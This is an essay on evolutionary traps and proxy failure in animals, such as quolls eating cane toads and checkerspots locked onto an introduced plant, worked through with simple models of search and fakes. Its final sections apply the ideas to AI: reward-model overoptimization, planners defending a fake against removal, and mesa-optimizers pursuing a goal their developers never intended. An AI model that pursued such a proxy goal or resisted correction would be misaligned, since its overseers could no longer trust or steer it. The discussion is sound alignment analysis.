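Tawny-flanked prinias took generations to evolve olive-green eggs that the cuckoo-finch can't match. An animal that learns can correct a mistake within its own lifetime, sometimes after a single bad meal. But learning fails against many traps and occasionally creates one, so a flexible animal won't necessarily act against its own fitness less often than one that relies on reflexes and inherited preferences.

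### Where learning breaks down

In *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, Greggor and colleagues divide learning into four steps. An animal perceives a cue, responds to it, experiences an outcome and adjusts its behaviour. If any step fails, the animal keeps making the mistake.

Perception can fail even when the animal's senses work, because animals tend to ignore cues that used to be uninformative. Birds time their breeding by day length where winter temperatures were a poor guide to spring, and they pay little attention to a warm winter now. Salmon memorise the smell of their home stream during a short period early in life and later follow it back to breed. If pollution interferes with the smell, they are unlikely to switch to landmarks.

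An animal that avoids something good never finds out that it is good. Whether it should try unfamiliar options depends on what it loses by trying them. Suppose a familiar food is always worth 5, and another food is worth 12 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, so that it averages only 4. An animal that keeps checking the second food, eats it when it is good and eats the familiar food the rest of the time averages about 7.3, minus whatever it loses by checking. If checking is dangerous, or the second food changes too fast to follow, the animal does better to stick with the familiar one. Animals whose ancestors lived among many poisonous prey should therefore seldom try a new kind of prey, even a harmless one.

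The outcome is most often what prevents learning. Individual learning can't correct mistakes that kill the animal or choices that come only once in a lifetime, which Greggor and colleagues call single-opportunity traps. In other cases the animal survives but isn't there to see the result. A frog lays her eggs in a pond and leaves, so if the pond now dries up too early and the tadpoles die, she won't learn to choose a deeper one next year.

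Even an animal that experiences the bad outcome may be slow to adjust. Suppose a feeding place used to provide food on a share *r* of visits and may now have stopped providing any. Each empty visit multiplies the odds that it has stopped by 1/(1 − *r*). If the initial chance that it had stopped was 1 percent, an ideal learner needs two empty visits to reach even odds when *r* is 0.9, but 21 when *r* is 0.2. Psychologists have long known that animals persist longer after rewards stop if the rewards were always irregular. A run of failures may just be bad luck, and the calculation suggests that an ideal learner with the same experience would also persist for quite a while.

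### Teaching quolls to avoid toads

The northern quoll is a carnivorous Australian marsupial about the size of a cat. Its prey includes frogs, and it also attacks cane toads, which people introduced to Queensland in 1935. The toads carry poisons very different from those of native frogs, and many quoll populations died out soon after toads arrived.

Quolls are well equipped to learn about bad food. Like many animals, they can develop a conditioned taste aversion, meaning that they avoid a food after it has made them ill, often after one experience. The trouble is that a large toad usually kills the quoll first. Suppose each attack on a toad is fatal with probability *m*, and a quoll that never learns attacks *n* toads. Its chance of dying is

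$$1 - (1 - m)^n.$$

If surviving one attack is enough to teach the quoll to leave toads alone, its chance of dying is *m*. With *m* at 0.2 and *n* at 5, learning reduces the risk from 67 percent to 20 percent. With *m* at 0.9, the risk falls only from nearly 100 percent to 90 percent. Learning is therefore much better at correcting mild mistakes that recur than deadly ones.

Conservationists can arrange for an animal to survive its first mistake. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, gave 31 captive-bred juvenile quolls a dead toad that weighed less than two grams, too little to kill them, and was laced with a chemical that causes nausea. Another 31 quolls got no training. The researchers then fitted all of them with radio collars and released them where toads were common.

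Apparent daily survival was 94 percent for trained females and 84 percent for untrained females. For males, it was 88 percent with training and 58 percent without. This measure partly confuses animals that left the area with animals that died. If only 58 percent of untrained males had actually survived each day, fewer than 1 in 200 would have been alive after ten days. The count of bodies is cruder but easier to interpret. The researchers found nine untrained quolls and four trained ones dead, and toads had killed at least five of the untrained animals and two of the trained ones.

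All seven of those victims were male. In the tests before release, no female attacked a toad, whether or not she had been trained. Male quolls are bolder with large unfamiliar prey and often bite without sniffing first, so some of the females' protection came from caution rather than learning.

The early follow-up was promising. Cremona, Spencer and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the last supper*, used genetic tests to trace the mothers of 12 wild-born quolls in Kakadu National Park, where conservationists had released trained animals. They found that trained females had bred and that their children and grandchildren had survived among toads. NESP Landscapes (2015), in *Can we mitigate cane toad impacts on northern quolls*, expected each generation of quolls to learn to avoid toads, so that a single round of baiting could protect a population.

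Training wild quolls was harder. Wilson, Kanowski and James, ecologists at the Australian Wildlife Conservancy, describe trials of sausage baits made of toad meat and a nausea-inducing chemical. About 60 percent of the quolls in a population ate one, and 40 to 70 percent of those didn't try a second, which suggests the baits put off only 24 to 42 percent of the population. *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023) reports that when toads reached the Kimberley region of Western Australia, four quoll populations without baits fell by 65 percent and three with baits fell by 94 percent.

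The baits probably didn't cause the larger decline, since the researchers hadn't assigned the sites at random. But the baits clearly failed to prevent it. In Indigo's trials, most animals had lost their aversion within 120 days, so a quoll could easily have forgotten the lesson before it met a toad. Indigo also suggests that earlier studies may have mistaken an inherited dislike of toads for a long-lasting learned one. If so, the grandchildren in Kakadu may have survived partly because of their genes.

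The same method seems to have worked on freshwater crocodiles. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, hung 2,395 baits over the water in four gorge systems. Each was a toad carcass without its poison glands, injected with lithium chloride, the chemical that Adams used to spoil the reward in his study of habits. Over five nights the crocodiles stopped taking toad but went on eating chicken, so they weren't simply full. When toads invaded, many crocodiles died at the unbaited site but not at nearby baited ones. Only one site was unbaited, however, because the researchers thought it unethical to leave more crocodiles unprotected.

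### Gannets that follow fishing boats

A quoll that attacks a large toad dies before it can learn. But learning can also lead animals to act against their own fitness, as it does with Cape gannets. These seabirds learn that fishing boats throw away fish and start following the boats, which at first benefits them by saving a long flight. But they come to rely on lower-quality food that is unsuitable for their chicks, according to Grémillet and colleagues, as cited by Greggor and colleagues.

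All four steps of learning work here. The gannet sees a boat, approaches it, gets a meal and does the same thing the next day. The error is in treating a full stomach as a good outcome. A full stomach is itself a proxy for fitness, and the bird can fill up on food that keeps an adult going but that a chick can't grow on. To correct the error, the bird would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time, and more experience will only strengthen the habit.

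The gannets illustrate the mechanism well, but they act against their own fitness only if they pass up better fish to follow fishing boats. If the boats have taken most of the live fish within reach, discarded fish may be the best food left.

Learning also backfires for the bird in Lotem's argument, but that bird draws the wrong conclusion from an unrepresentative first brood, whereas the gannet correctly learns where food is easy to get.

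### Do cleverer species fall into fewer traps?

The evidence that better learners adjust better is weak. Species do differ in what they can learn. Some wild chimpanzees have learned to deactivate snares, which snails probably can't do. But Greggor and colleagues conclude that learning ability alone can be a poor predictor of how well a species adjusts, and they point out that even humans are still drawn to sugar and fat. They consider it more important that the kind of learning matches the kind of trap. Flatworms, for instance, learn quickly about predators and little else, but that is enough if their problem is a new predator.

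The cane toad invasion offers a rough comparison, since many predators met the same poisonous animal. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that monitor lizards stop eating toads soon after toads arrive, and that this avoidance lasts at least 80 years. About 40 percent of monitors that had never met a toad already refused to eat one. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodile populations came to avoid toads in less than eight years. In *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, rainbowfish from waters with toads attacked toad tadpoles about once every four trials by the third day, while fish from waters without toads attacked about twice per trial. The fish from toad-free waters eventually attacked less too, and after direct exposure to the tadpoles the two groups no longer differed.

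Mammals generally have larger brains for their size than reptiles or fish, yet quolls are the ones that disappeared from much of their range. The comparison suggests that caution, and the chance to survive a first mistake, can matter more than general intelligence. It doesn't show that a large brain is a handicap, because monitors and crocodiles also died in large numbers, and a fish that bites a tadpole takes a different risk from a quoll that bites an adult toad.

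Comparisons within species are no more conclusive. Greggor and colleagues cite evidence that urban birds sample more before changing their feeding preferences, possibly because cities are more variable. But it's unclear whether city life makes birds sample more or birds that sample more do better in cities. Bold animals find new food sooner, but they also approach new dangers sooner. Researchers don't yet know how much fear of novelty affects susceptibility to traps.

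Success in cities would be a poor test of the idea, because a large-brained bird might thrive there by eating many kinds of food, without ever having faced a trap. A better test would expose related species to the same trap and measure both preference and fitness in each. Even studies of a single species have rarely measured both.

### Have moths evolved to avoid lamps?

When individuals can't learn, selection may still correct the error over generations. Moths near city lights are a good test case because some populations have lived around lamps for many generations.

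Altermatt and Ebert (2016) collected young caterpillars of the spindle ermine moth from 11 populations in Switzerland and France, five in brightly lit urban areas and six in dark countryside. They raised them all under the same conditions (a common-garden experiment) so that differences between the adults would be more likely to reflect inheritance. They then released the adults at one end of a cage 5.7 metres long and checked a light trap at the other end eight hours later. Moths from urban populations responded 30 percent less strongly to the light than moths from the countryside.

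Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, measured 680 of the same moths to find out why. Urban males had wings 3.9 percent smaller in area than those of rural males, and urban females had wings 2 percent narrower than those of rural females. Moths with smaller wings were less likely to fly to the light. Van de Schoot and colleagues therefore think urban moths reach lamps less often because they are less mobile.

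The evidence for this argument is inconsistent between the sexes, since the difference between urban and rural wings was clearest in males, while the link between small wings and staying away from the light was clearest in females. The researchers also couldn't measure the moths' eyes, so duller vision remains a possible explanation. Smaller wings may also have evolved for a reason unrelated to lamps. The caterpillars feed only on spindle trees, and where these grow in scattered patches, a moth that stays put may do better.

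If reduced mobility is the explanation, the moths still have the reflex that turns their backs to the brightest light, but they are less likely to fly near enough to a lamp for it to trap them. That could still save lives, but less mobile moths also spread less easily to new habitat and exchange fewer genes with other populations.

The difference may not be genetic either, because the caterpillars had spent their earliest days in the city or the countryside, and their mothers had lived there too. Tüzün, De Meester and Hölker (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night*, make this criticism of most studies in the field and find little evidence so far that animals have evolved in response to artificial light. Experiments that raised several generations in the laboratory avoid this problem. Two of them, one on a ground cricket and one on the latticed heath moth, found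 no sign of adaptation. A third tested the fourth generation of a fruit fly and found that light affected flies from urban populations less than flies from rural ones.

The cricket and heath moth studies mainly tested whether light disrupts the insects' preparation for winter, not whether insects fly to lamps, so they are weak evidence that moths can't evolve to avoid light. With so few good experiments, we can't tell whether the ermine moth is one of many such species or a rare exception.

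### What selection needs

Selection can correct a mistake only if animals differ in how they respond to the cue and pass those differences on. Breeders use a simple equation for this:

$$R = h^2 S.$$

*S* is the difference between the average of the animals that breed and the average of the whole population, *R* is how much the average changes in the next generation, and *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on. If heritability is 0.2, the next generation's average moves only a fifth of the way from the old population average to the parents' average.

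The population must also last long enough. Biologists speak of evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population adapts in time to avoid extinction. Suppose each animal that follows a bad cue leaves 0.5 surviving young on average, each animal that avoids it leaves 1.2, and the young respond exactly as their parents did. If a share *f* of the *N*₀ animals avoid the cue at the start, the population after *t* generations is

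$$N_t = N_0\left[(1-f)\,0.5^t + f\,1.2^t\right].$$

With 10,000 animals, ten of which avoid the cue, the population drops to about 70 before it recovers. With 1,000 animals and one avoider, it drops to about seven, and a single bad winter could finish it off. If 40 percent avoid the cue from the start, as 40 percent of the monitors refused toad, a population of 10,000 never falls below 7,200. (Nobody has shown that the monitors' refusal is inherited, though.)

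Animals can also escape a trap by evolving to tolerate it. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* models insects whose larvae grow inside other insects, and which start laying eggs in an invasive host that their young can't survive in. In some runs the insects evolved to avoid the new host, and in others to use it. The outcome depended heavily on how efficiently they searched and how much their preference varied genetically.

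Some quolls may be going through a rescue now. Watson, Beca and colleagues report that quoll numbers at eight sites in the Artesian Range of the Kimberley fell by 73 percent after toads arrived, but quolls were still present at most sites in the wet season of 2022–23. *Population genomics of a predatory mammal reveals patterns of decline* identifies stretches of quoll DNA associated with the presence of toads. That would fit selection for avoiding toads, but the association alone doesn't show what those genes do. Quolls may also have survived because mothers teach their young to avoid toads, or because the rocky terrain offers more protection from other threats.

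### The butterfly that adapted and died out

Edith's checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow in Carson City, Nevada, had heritable variation, plenty of survivors and enough time to adapt. They adapted quickly, and the population died out as a result. Singer and Parmesan followed the population for more than thirty years (*Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, 2018).

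The butterflies originally laid their eggs mainly on *Collinsia*, a small native plant that withers early in the season. A female that feeds for longer as a caterpillar can lay more eggs, but she lays them later, so her young are more likely to starve when the plants wither. Cattle ranching then brought in *Plantago*, a European plantain that stays green all season. Caterpillars grew about 18 percent more slowly on it but were much more likely to survive. In 1982, 24 percent of eggs on *Plantago* produced caterpillars that reached their second stage, compared with 4 percent on *Collinsia*.

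The butterflies could use the new plant from the start. Caterpillars from nearby populations that had never encountered *Plantago* survived on it as well as the local ones did when Singer and Parmesan's team placed them there. The females' preference had to change. No female tested from those nearby populations preferred *Plantago*, although about a fifth accepted both plants equally. At Schneider's Meadow, about 7 percent preferred it in 1982 and about half did by 1990. All the females tested there in 2005 and 2007 preferred it.

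This was evolution, not learning. The researchers estimated the heritability of the preference at 0.9. They also fed *Collinsia* to laboratory-raised offspring of butterflies caught in 1983 and 1990, and the 1990 group still had a stronger preference for *Plantago*. A female couldn't have learned from her own results which plant was better, because she doesn't stay to see how her caterpillars do.

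In 1993 Singer, Parmesan and Thomas warned that the butterflies might come to depend on a farming practice that people could abandon faster than the butterflies could adapt. In late 2005, after the owner died, the meadow was sold and grazing stopped. By March 2007 grass had grown up around 96 percent of the *Plantago* plants. Later measurements found that egg-laying sites were more than 7°C cooler on shaded plants than on exposed ones. Checkerspot caterpillars need warmth, and they could no longer bask on bare ground next to their food. Searches from 2008 to 2012 found no butterflies.

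*Collinsia* was still growing nearby, mostly in dry sagebrush at the meadow's edge, where grass surrounded only about 10 percent of the plants even in 2007. Singer and Parmesan think that the population would probably have survived if some females had kept using it. But selection had worked against those females for decades. Based on the 1982 figures, a female that laid a fifth of her eggs on *Collinsia* would have had about a sixth fewer surviving young than one that laid them all on *Plantago*. Using both plants was a disadvantage every year and would have helped only once, so selection removed the variation that could have saved the population.

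By 2008 the grass had mostly thinned out again and surrounded only 19 percent of the *Plantago*. Butterflies returned to the meadow in 2013 and 2014, and a thorough search in 2014 found nine groups of caterpillars, all on *Collinsia*. The nearest known population was almost 38 kilometres away, a long way for a butterfly whose fastest recorded spread was 4.5 kilometres in ten years. A fire there in 2012 had made the *Collinsia* larger and longer-lived, and the resulting boom in butterflies probably supplied the colonists. The meadow had returned to its original state, so the same thing could happen again.

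This evidence comes from one population, and Singer and Parmesan infer the cause of its extinction partly from the effects of cooler ground on other butterflies. *Plantago* may have saved the population earlier. After a record frost in 1988, the only survivors the researchers found were in a small sheltered area where no *Collinsia* grew.

Singer and Parmesan argue that this doesn't fit the usual definitions of a trap, because the new plant was better than the old one when the butterflies adopted it. In the 1980s, females that preferred *Plantago* were acting in line with their fitness. Their preference began to work against it only when grazing stopped and *Collinsia* became the safer choice. Selection had favoured whatever worked under grazing, regardless of whether grazing would last. By the time it stopped, the preference was universal, so nearly the whole population made the mistake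 at once.

### How long losses last

Severe losses tend to end sooner than mild ones, provided that some animals avoid the trap and pass the tendency on. Suppose 1 percent of a population avoids a trap, and every other animal loses a share *d* of its fitness. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of avoiders to the rest by 1/(1 − *d*), and the number of generations until avoiders make up half the population is

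$$n = \frac{\ln 99}{-\ln(1-d)}.$$

If the trap reduces fitness by 90 percent, this takes two generations. At 10 percent it takes 44, and at 1 percent about 457. A trap that kills one animal in a hundred also reduces average fitness by 1 percent and lasts about as long, so a trap's duration is a poor guide to its severity. Severe traps that catch nearly every animal either end quickly or wipe out the population, while mild or rare ones can continue for centuries.

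Flexible behavior can reduce the loss to each animal and keep a population alive while it evolves. But an animal that learns to avoid the trap survives whatever its genes, which weakens selection for inherited avoidance. Indigo (2021), in *Effects of learning and adaptation on population viability*, simulated quolls that could inherit an aversion to toads or learn one from their mothers. Training reduced the risk of extinction only if the heritability of the aversion was below 20 percent and trained mothers taught more than 70 percent of their young. Under those conditions, genetic adaptation took longer, but learning kept the population alive until it was complete.

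In a simpler version of the model, genetic adaptation stopped once mothers passed on the lesson reliably enough. The young in such a population would still be born ready to attack toads. If a few years without toads interrupted this teaching, the next toads to arrive could kill them, as the first toads killed their ancestors.

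## Whether stronger optimization makes divergence worse

Learning and selection each correct some mistakes and cause others. Is there a general reason to expect more optimization of any kind to make animals act more against their own fitness?

### A general theory of proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that stronger optimization makes divergence worse. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared the plague paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear, and some residents bred rats for the reward.

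John and colleagues describe such cases with four terms. The regulator (the colonial government) pursues a goal (fewer rats) by rewarding or selecting agents (the residents) according to a proxy (the number of tails). The terms also apply where no people are involved. When peahens choose mates, they are the regulator, the peacocks are the agents, healthy offspring are the goal and the tail is the proxy. A regulator usually needs a proxy because it can't observe its goal directly or foresee all the consequences of an agent's behaviour.

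Pressure toward failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents, such as payment, survival or a chance to mate, and they can raise it without serving the goal, as people in Hanoi did by breeding rats. Agents then tend to end up raising the proxy in the easiest way, whatever that does to the goal. John and colleagues expect the pressure to grow with the stakes and with the complexity of the system, though they say the idea about complexity still needs rigorous testing.

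Selection can find the easier method even when the agents don't intend any of this. In primate pregnancy, for example, mothers' bodies originally relied on luteinizing hormone as an early sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a hormone that mimics it, chorionic gonadotropin, which improved their chances of survival. Over time, mothers' bodies came to require more of the hormone, embryos produced enormous amounts, and mutations made it last longer in the blood.

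John and colleagues argue that selection on the regulator limits how far the proxy can diverge from the goal, because a company that rewards its staff for useless work may go bankrupt and a female that falls for deceptive signals leaves fewer descendants. They expect the worst failures in human institutions that face little such pressure. A poor proxy can still persist if selection on the regulator is weak or if better information takes too much effort to get.

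Reed warblers and cuckoos fit the theory well. The warbler is the regulator, the chicks are the agents and begging is the proxy. Warblers feed chicks according to their begging, so a cuckoo chick can get food without being their offspring. Selection on the warblers limits the damage mainly by limiting how many nests are affected, so it reduces the average loss across a population much more than the loss to each affected bird. Where parasitism is too rare for rejecting cuckoos to improve a warbler's fitness, warblers can go on losing whole broods indefinitely.

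Sometimes it doesn't limit even the average. In a commentary published with the article, Haig points out that natural selection favours short-term genetic advantages and doesn't guarantee that a lineage will survive. Among the checkerspots, selection spread the preference that later destroyed the population.

### Objections to the theory

Kapeller and colleagues argue that a proxy can fail even when no feedback makes it worse. Scientific publishers earn profit margins of 20 to 40 percent, partly because researchers write and review papers for free and copyright gives publishers a monopoly. Profit is therefore a poor measure of how well these firms perform, even if no one has found a new way to inflate it. Mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt are a similar case. The theory requires consequences for the agent, but a road gains nothing from the eggs, so no feedback worsens the mismatch, which lasts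 as long as the roads do.

John and colleagues also expect random change to break proxies, because a proxy can reflect only the environments that shaped it, and there are countless others. This explains why traps occur, but it gives no reason for them to get worse as optimization gets stronger.

Burns compares proxies with the mental shortcuts people use, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These shortcuts sometimes mislead, but they don't seem to get worse with use. Burns suggests this is partly because a person's memory has no goal that conflicts with good judgment, whereas the residents of Hanoi cared more about a steady income than about fewer rats. Water has no conflicting goal either, which may help explain why polarized light served mayflies well for so long.

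Divergence doesn't require a conflict of goals, though. In John and colleagues' account of addiction, possible actions compete for reinforcement in the brain, which uses dopamine as a proxy for value. Many drugs interfere with the dopamine signal directly, so drug-taking wins the competition even though habits have no goals. The gannets' habit of following boats may outcompete other actions in a similar way.

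Peacocks are a more doubtful case. Nonacs argues that if most peahens prefer large tails, a peahen that mates with a healthy but plain male will have healthy sons that few females want. A mate's large tail therefore predicts how many grandchildren she will have, which is what matters for her fitness. *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (2022) describes peacocks as an evolutionary dead end. It argues that mate choice locally outweighs the pressure from predators and hunger, and that peacocks would do badly if predators became more dangerous or food scarcer. Both accounts can be right, because each peahen may choose the best mate for her own fitness while the population becomes less able to cope with change. Roughly the same thing happened to the checkerspots.

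Nonacs also points out that animals can keep relying on a proxy even when others often exploit it. Many harmless species copy the warning colours of poisonous ones, yet predators still avoid those colours because attacking a poisonous animal can be far worse than missing a meal. The same reasoning applies to reed warblers that keep suspicious eggs, since throwing out one of their own would also be a serious mistake.

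Two other commentaries suggest that the relative strength of the two sides matters more than the strength of either. Harris compares how fast observers change their preference for a signal, how fast signallers invest more in it and how fast it becomes easier to produce. Signals that are hard to produce can stay reliable if preferences change much faster than signals grow and producing them gets hardly any easier. If preferences change slowly, exaggerated signals can persist.

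Moldoveanu gives the example of a salesperson whose commission rises from 10 to 20 percent as her sales within a quarter grow. On $4 million of sales a year, she earns $400,000 if she spreads them evenly and $650,000 if she closes them all in one quarter. She only has to be slightly more sophisticated than the employer who designed the scheme in order to exploit it. Cuckoos have a comparable advantage over their hosts, because selection acts more strongly on cuckoos. Stronger selection on cuckoos alone should tend to increase hosts' losses, and stronger selection on hosts alone should tend to reduce them. If selection on both became stronger, losses could rise or fall.

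### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Some of these disagreements arise because proxies fail in different ways. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once someone uses it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure. In the regressional kind, the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus noise:

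$$M = G + \text{noise}.$$

An option with a very high score is probably good, but part of its score is probably luck, so it tends to be worse than it looks. This happens with every imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It describes this kind of failure as the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount high scores accordingly.

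Extremal failure occurs when the highest scores lie outside the range in which the measure worked. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. A measure can also fail at the extremes because it was based on too few observations. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be abrupt.

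In causal failure, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who simply raises students' marks hasn't taught them anything. In adversarial failure, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's measure as

$$M_R = G_R + X,$$

where *X* is anything that raises the score without serving the regulator's goal. An adversary benefits by attaching its own goal to options with a high *X*, because the regulator tends to choose them. For a reed warbler, a cuckoo's unusually rapid begging is part of *X*.

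The animal cases fit these categories unevenly.

| Case | Closest kind | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Mayflies on asphalt, dragonflies on oil | Extremal | People, not the insects' choices, put the extreme surfaces there |
| Moths at lamps | Extremal | The moth uses light to stay upright and doesn't choose the brightest place |
| Longspurs in introduced plants | Regressional | The error isn't random, because a whole habitat is worse than it looks |
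| Blackcaps in plantations, buntings at forest edges | Extremal | The harm comes from predators, not from how extreme the cue is |
| Songbirds raising cuckoos or cowbirds | Adversarial | The parasite doesn't need to know how the host chooses |
| Octopuses in fishers' pots | Adversarial | A good fit, since fishers know what octopuses like |
| Birds that would learn the wrong chick | Extremal, from too few observations | The first brood is unrepresentative but not extreme |
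| Gannets behind fishing boats | Causal | The discarded fish may be the best food left |
| Quolls eating toads | Extremal | A toad resembles ordinary prey |
| Checkerspots after grazing stopped | None | A change in farming, not selection, made the plant dangerous |

The main difficulty is that Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" only when optimization itself breaks the link between measure and goal. In most of these animal cases, people broke the link by paving roads, spilling oil or installing lamps. A mayfly with only a weak preference for polarized light would still sometimes lay her eggs on a road. But her strong preference contributes too, because it makes her choose asphalt even when water is available.

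*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category seems too broad to be very useful. The animal cases support this objection. Cuckoos and octopus fishers fall into the same category, although fishers plan and a blind cuckoo chick a few hours old doesn't. The category describes a conflict of interests well, but it doesn't help determine what planning adds.

### When searching more helps

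Two small models make it easier to see what search does. They are illustrations with invented numbers, not estimates for real animals.

Suppose an animal inspects *n* options and takes the one with the highest proxy value. Measure the proxy *P* and fitness *F* in standard deviations from their averages, and let the correlation between them be 0.5. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then

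$$F = 0.5P + E,$$

where *E* is everything that affects fitness but is unrelated to the proxy. Choosing by *P* doesn't favour high or low values of *E*, so *E* averages zero in the chosen option. Expected fitness is therefore half the expected proxy value. The highest of 10 random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. Halving these figures gives the expected fitness of the animal's choice:

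| Options inspected | Fitness of the chosen option | Fitness of the best option |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.51 |

The more the animal searches, the better it does on average, but the fitness gap between its choice and the best option also grows, from zero to 1.25 standard deviations. In this strict sense, divergence increases with search.

This divergence is mild, though. If an average option yields four young, with a standard deviation of one, the depth of loss is roughly 14 percent with 10 options and 19 percent with 100. On average, searching more never leaves the animal worse off. No other rule that uses only this proxy would do better, so the loss comes from what the animal can't detect.

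The effect of stronger optimization depends on how the errors in the measure are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed. When they follow a power law, huge errors are far more common. If their tail is also thicker than that of the goal, a higher score goes with a *lower* value of the goal among the highest-scoring options, because an extreme score is then a sign of an extreme error.

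### When searching more hurts

A fake is an error of this extreme kind. Suppose a share *q* of options are fakes, and the animal takes a fake whenever it meets one. The chance of meeting at least one fake among *n* options is then $1 - (1 - q)^n$, the same formula as for habitat traps.

If 1 percent of options are fakes, the risk is 1 percent for an animal that inspects one option and 63 percent for an animal that inspects 100. If half of the options are fakes, the risk is already 50 percent at the first option, and further search can at most double it. Search therefore makes the biggest proportional difference where fakes are rare. (If they are extremely rare, the risk can stay low anyway. With one fake in 10,000 options, it is only about 1 percent after 100 inspections.)

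The two models can be combined. Suppose a real option yields four young on average, with a standard deviation of one as before, and a fake yields none. If *m* is the average highest value in *n* draws (0, 1.54 or 2.51 here), the expected number of young is

$$(1-q)^n(4 + 0.5m).$$

| Options inspected | No fakes | 1% fakes | 1% fakes, 90% of them detected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
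| 10 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

If 1 percent of options are fakes and an animal can't detect them, it does best by inspecting about six options. An animal that inspects 100 raises fewer than half as many young as one that takes the first option it finds. If the animal detects and rejects 90 percent of the fakes, only one option in 1,000 can still fool it. Its risk of being fooled after inspecting 100 options then falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, and a long search is worthwhile again.

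Planning could provide this kind of detection. A dragonfly that could predict getting stuck in the oil would have a reason not to land. But planning also lets an animal consider more options, including distant and imagined ones. If one option in 100 is a fake, an animal that detects 90 percent of fakes and considers 1,000 options has a 63 percent chance of falling for at least one, the same as an animal that detects none and considers 100.

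Real detection may also be less even than the model assumes. A mayfly that can't tell one road from water probably can't tell the next one either, so an animal may detect every fake of a certain kind or none of them. Looking further ahead doesn't help if the prediction rests on the same misleading cue. A planner that concludes from polarized light that a road is water will predict that its eggs will hatch there.

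Animals can get some protection without foresight. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that a varied set of proxies guards against failure because no single one dominates. In the model, if only one fake in ten also passes a second test, requiring both tests works as well as detecting 90 percent of fakes. The animal has to require both, though, because if it adds its cues together, as reed warblers seem to do with mouths and calls, an exploiter needs to exaggerate only one of them.

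Each kind of optimization affects a different part of these models. Search inside the animal sets *n*. Selection on the species improves the correlation between proxy and fitness, and the rate at which animals detect fakes, but only for conditions their ancestors faced. Selection on an exploiter makes fakes more common or harder to detect. The size of the loss therefore depends on the strength of optimization, but doesn't always grow with it. An animal doesn't need to search much to go astray in the first place, since a single look at a single fake can be enough.

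### Meeting fakes, searching for them and making them

Both models take the supply of fakes as given, which is realistic for many animals. A mayfly meets a road because it runs beside her stream, and a reed warbler meets a cuckoo's egg because a cuckoo lays it in her nest. Their losses depend mostly on how common roads and cuckoos are, and the warbler wouldn't change her risk by searching more.

Other animals find fakes by moving toward higher and higher proxy values. Flies beside the Hudson's tributaries gathered at trays that polarized light more strongly than any natural water, and gannets return to boats that fed them before. These animals can go no further than the most extreme option within their reach.

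An animal that plans may be able to make something more extreme. Aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. Sweetness evolved as a proxy for energy, so by that standard aspartame is a fake, but John and colleagues don't regard it as a failure. People choose it because they want sweetness without the calories, and in a world of plentiful food this may well be good for them. Addictive drugs are worse. They act on the brain's own measure of value, and as users become less sensitive to a drug, they seek larger doses and neglect other needs. Once an animal can make its own fakes, the share *q* is no longer a fixed feature of its surroundings.

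Natural selection can produce fakes without a planner, as it did with cuckoo eggs that pass for the host's. But Bartlett criticises John and colleagues for treating natural selection and deliberate choice as equivalent, because a planner can work toward something that isn't useful yet, while selection can favour only what already works. A cuckoo's egg had to fool some hosts at every stage of its evolution. People build distilleries even though a distillery is no use to a drinker until it is finished.

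Planners can also make fakes for their own use, whereas a cuckoo's egg benefits the cuckoo at the host's expense. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, used the term "adversarial" only for systems that actively manipulate their proxy. The models it tested were too weak to do this.

Finally, a planner can defend its access to a fake, which makes the fake much harder to remove. If workers covered the road near Budapest with something rough and pale, the mayflies would presumably go back to the stream, and they would do nothing to stop the work. A person who depends on a drug may foresee an attempt to take it away and hide it, find a new supplier or resist treatment.

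The same foresight can also protect a proxy that still works. A checkerspot that understood why *Plantago* was safe could have tried to keep the cattle in the meadow, or at least gone back to laying its eggs on *Collinsia* when the cattle left.

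## What the animal cases show about trained AI systems

The usual argument from evolution to AI is about humans, who can plan well enough to keep cattle in a meadow to protect a food plant. Natural selection favored brains that led to more descendants, and training adjusts a neural network to increase a reward or reduce an error measure. Selection produced humans, who search for ways to get what they care about and now use contraception. By analogy, training could produce an AI system that plans toward a goal its developers didn't intend.

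Hubinger and colleagues call the outer process the base optimizer and its standard of success the base objective. If the process produces a system that itself searches, the system's own criterion for choosing is its mesa-objective. In their example of how the two might differ, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may skilfully head for the red objects instead. The paper defines the inner alignment problem as the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

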